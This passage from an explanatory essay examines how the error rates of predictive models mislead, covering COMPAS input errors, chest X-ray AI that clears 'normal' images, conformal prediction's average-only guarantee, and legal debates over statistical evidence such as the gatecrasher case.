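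Their article is an editorial and doesn't count how many models have each fault, so "almost all" is a judgement rather than a finding. The second Epic model is a partial counterexample, since its reported AUC held up elsewhere. But nobody could have known that without the outside test, so they are right to ask journals to require one.

A hospital can also test a model on its own patients before switching on the alerts, but this takes a long time if the disease is rare. At MetroHealth's rate of sepsis, a hospital would need about 5,600 visits to see 100 cases, and its estimate of the share of cases the model detects would still have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

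### Mistakes in the inputs

A model that works well on accurate records can still fail for a person whose record is wrong. At the 1% rate of typing errors used in the comparison of COMPAS and CORELS, about 73% of COMPAS forms would contain at least one mistake. For 95% of forms to have no mistakes, clerks could make at most about one mistake per 2,500 entries.

If only one mistake in 20 is serious enough to move a defendant into a different risk category, an average of 1.3 mistakes per form would put about 6% of defendants in the wrong category. Rudin calls this procedurally unfair, because two people with identical histories could get different bail decisions by chance.

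A published error rate includes these typing errors only if researchers tested the model on forms as clerks filled them in. If they first corrected the data, or took it from a cleaner source, the model will do worse in court than in the test.

Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to correct. Rebecca Wexler (2017), in *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail*, describes Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York who was refused parole despite an almost perfect record of rehabilitation. He found a mistake in the answers behind his COMPAS score. Because the company kept the weights secret, he could not show how much the mistake had affected his score, and he failed to get it corrected.

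### Models that pass hard cases to people

A developer can lower a model's error rate by letting it answer only when it is confident and sending every other case to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction. Evaluating it requires both the share of cases the model answers and the error rate among those answers. Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers the error rate but sends more cases to people.

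Chest X-rays suit this approach because many are normal and radiologists are scarce. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of AI that labels some X-rays as normal without a radiologist and passes on the rest. They report that the AI handled 42.3% of images on average, but the studies varied widely. The table gives results for four of them, calculated from the review's counts.

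| Study | Images the AI called normal | Share of those that were abnormal | Share of all abnormal images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, hospital patients | 8.5% | 7.7% | 0.9% |
| South Korea, health screening | 42.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| United Arab Emirates, visa applicants | 71.5% | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| India, general population | 99.8% | 0.1% | 33% |

The AI in the Indian study missed a third of the abnormal images, but only one in 1,000 of its "normal" labels was wrong, because only three images in 1,000 were abnormal. The Danish AI missed fewer than 1% of abnormal images, but one in 13 of its "normal" labels was wrong, because most of the patients had abnormal X-rays. A low error rate on the cases a model answers can therefore mean that the model is good or that the disease is rare.

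The review concludes that such systems are ready for clinical use, on weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests. Only two of the 11 studies followed patients forward in time, and the reviewers rated five as having a high risk of bias. The most impressive result, 290 wrong labels among about 315,000, comes from an earlier study led by Vasilev. The review reports that this AI found 99.9% of abnormal images, but it gets that figure by counting as abnormal all 260,000 images that the AI passed on, nearly half of a general screening population. If only 5% of the images were actually abnormal, the AI missed about 1% of the abnormal ones, ten times the rate that the review's figure implies.

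Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. They note that UK law still requires a person to sign off every report. They also cite studies in which AI found over 99% of abnormal images but correctly cleared only 28–67% of normal ones, so radiologists would still have to read many normal X-rays.

Nash and colleagues worry most that nobody will notice if the AI gets worse. Hospitals now find errors partly by comparing radiologists' reports, and they can't do this if no radiologist looks at the X-ray. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists reread a random sample of the images that the AI called normal. By the 3/n rule, a hospital that wants to show that fewer than one in 1,000 of these images is wrongly called normal would need radiologists to reread about 3,000 of them without finding an error. It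 would have to repeat the check whenever the software or the patients changed.

### A guarantee that holds only on average

Conformal prediction lets a model express doubt without refusing to answer. Instead of one diagnosis, the doctor gets a list that contains the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out the theory in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005). A common version works as follows:

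1. Take 99 patients whose diagnoses are known and whom the developer did not use to train the model.
2. Give each patient a "surprise score", which is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and note the 90th. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis with a surprise score of 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

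If the model gives a new patient a 70% chance of pneumonia, 20% of a blood clot and 10% of heart failure, the list of possible diagnoses includes pneumonia and a blood clot but not heart failure. Patients with puzzling symptoms tend to get longer lists.

The guarantee holds however bad the model is, because it depends only on how the patients' surprise scores rank. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, their score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. A bad model produces lists that are too long to be useful. A stricter guarantee of 99.9% needs at least 999 other patients, and with fewer the list has to include every possible diagnosis.

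The 90% is an average over all patients. Suppose the list contains the right diagnosis for 94% of 900 majority patients but only 54% of 100 minority patients. The list is then right for 846 plus 54, or 900 of 1,000 patients, so the guarantee holds even though the list misses the right diagnosis for 46% of minority patients. Such gaps between groups can occur, as they did with the false matches in face recognition.

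A hospital can fix this for any group it knows about by using separate patients to set the cut-off for that group, but it can't do so for every individual. *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee 90% for every kind of patient and still give useful answers, unless it makes assumptions about the data. A patient may be an elderly woman, a smoker and a diabetic, and the hospital's past cases may include nobody quite like her.

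The guarantee also fails if the new patients come from a different population, as they would if Michigan used Emory's cut-off. It applies to a hospital's patients as a whole, so a doctor who tells one patient "there is a 90% chance that your illness is on this list" may be badly wrong.

### The spectator who may have paid

Courts face an older form of this problem, in which people accept the figure for a group but doubt that it justifies acting against one member. Suppose 100 people are watching a match, and ticket sales show that 99 of them got in without paying. The stadium sues one spectator, chosen at random from the 100. Civil courts usually ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not, and the stadium's claim is 99% likely to be true. Yet few people would hold the spectator liable on that figure alone. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a similar case in 1977, and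 the example of the prisoners in the yard raises the same difficulty for criminal trials.

The intuition is puzzling because people readily accept less reliable evidence. If a guard testified that he saw this spectator climb the fence, most courts would believe him, even though eyewitnesses are wrong more than 1% of the time.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, ask what would have happened if the spectator had paid. The guard would probably not have testified to seeing him climb the fence. The ticket figures would hardly have changed, and the stadium could still have used them to sue him. The paper calls the guard's testimony "sensitive" to the truth, a different meaning from the sensitivity of a medical test.

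They think courts should care about this because of its effect on behaviour, not for its own sake. Suppose a ticket costs £20 and the court orders gatecrashers to pay £200. If the court finds everyone liable whenever 99% have not paid, an honest spectator loses £220 and a gatecrasher £200, so nobody has a reason to buy a ticket. If the court relies on guards, buying a ticket is a good way to avoid being ordered to pay.

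The same argument applies to the CORELS list, which predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20. A court that jailed people on that rule would treat a law-abiding 19-year-old man the same as one who was planning a burglary, and neither could change the result by behaving well. This objection is weaker for the rules about earlier offences, because a person can avoid committing those offences.

David Papineau replies in *The Disvalue of Knowledge* (2021) that concern with whether courts know that someone is guilty distorts their use of statistical evidence. His case looks strong when we compare error rates. If a court convicts 1,000 people on testimony that is right 95% of the time, 50 of them are innocent, compared with ten if it relies on statistics that are right 99% of the time. A court that accepts the testimony but refuses the statistics seems to care more about the kind of evidence than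 about how many innocent people it punishes.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher can answer that the 99% would not last, because verdicts of this kind would remove people's reason to obey the law. That answer is good if courts announce such a policy, but weaker for a single unexpected verdict, which would affect no one's behaviour and still seems unfair to the spectator. So incentives probably explain only part of the intuition against such verdicts.

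Martin Smith's *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018) gives an account that also covers the single verdict. If the guard's testimony is false, there must be an explanation, such as poor light or a lie, and a defence lawyer can look for it. If the spectator turns out to have paid, no explanation is needed, because everyone knew that one person had. This fits what most people feel about the case, but it may not comfort someone convicted because a guard was mistaken.

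On either account, a method's low error rate can support punishment if the method would probably have given a different answer about an innocent person. Fingerprint examination meets this condition because an examiner would very rarely have declared a match if the mark had come from somebody else. Other evidence can then show whether the defendant had a reason to be there. A statistic about a group does not meet the condition, whether it is 99 in 100 or 999,999 in a million.

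However accurate a prediction of rearrest is, it cannot justify punishment, because the defendant has not yet committed the predicted crime. A court may still detain a dangerous person to protect others, much as a health authority may quarantine someone with an infectious disease, but it then owes that person better conditions than punishment would involve and a chance to show that the prediction is wrong. Doctors can act on group figures more freely, because they treat a patient for the patient's own good and the patient can refuse.
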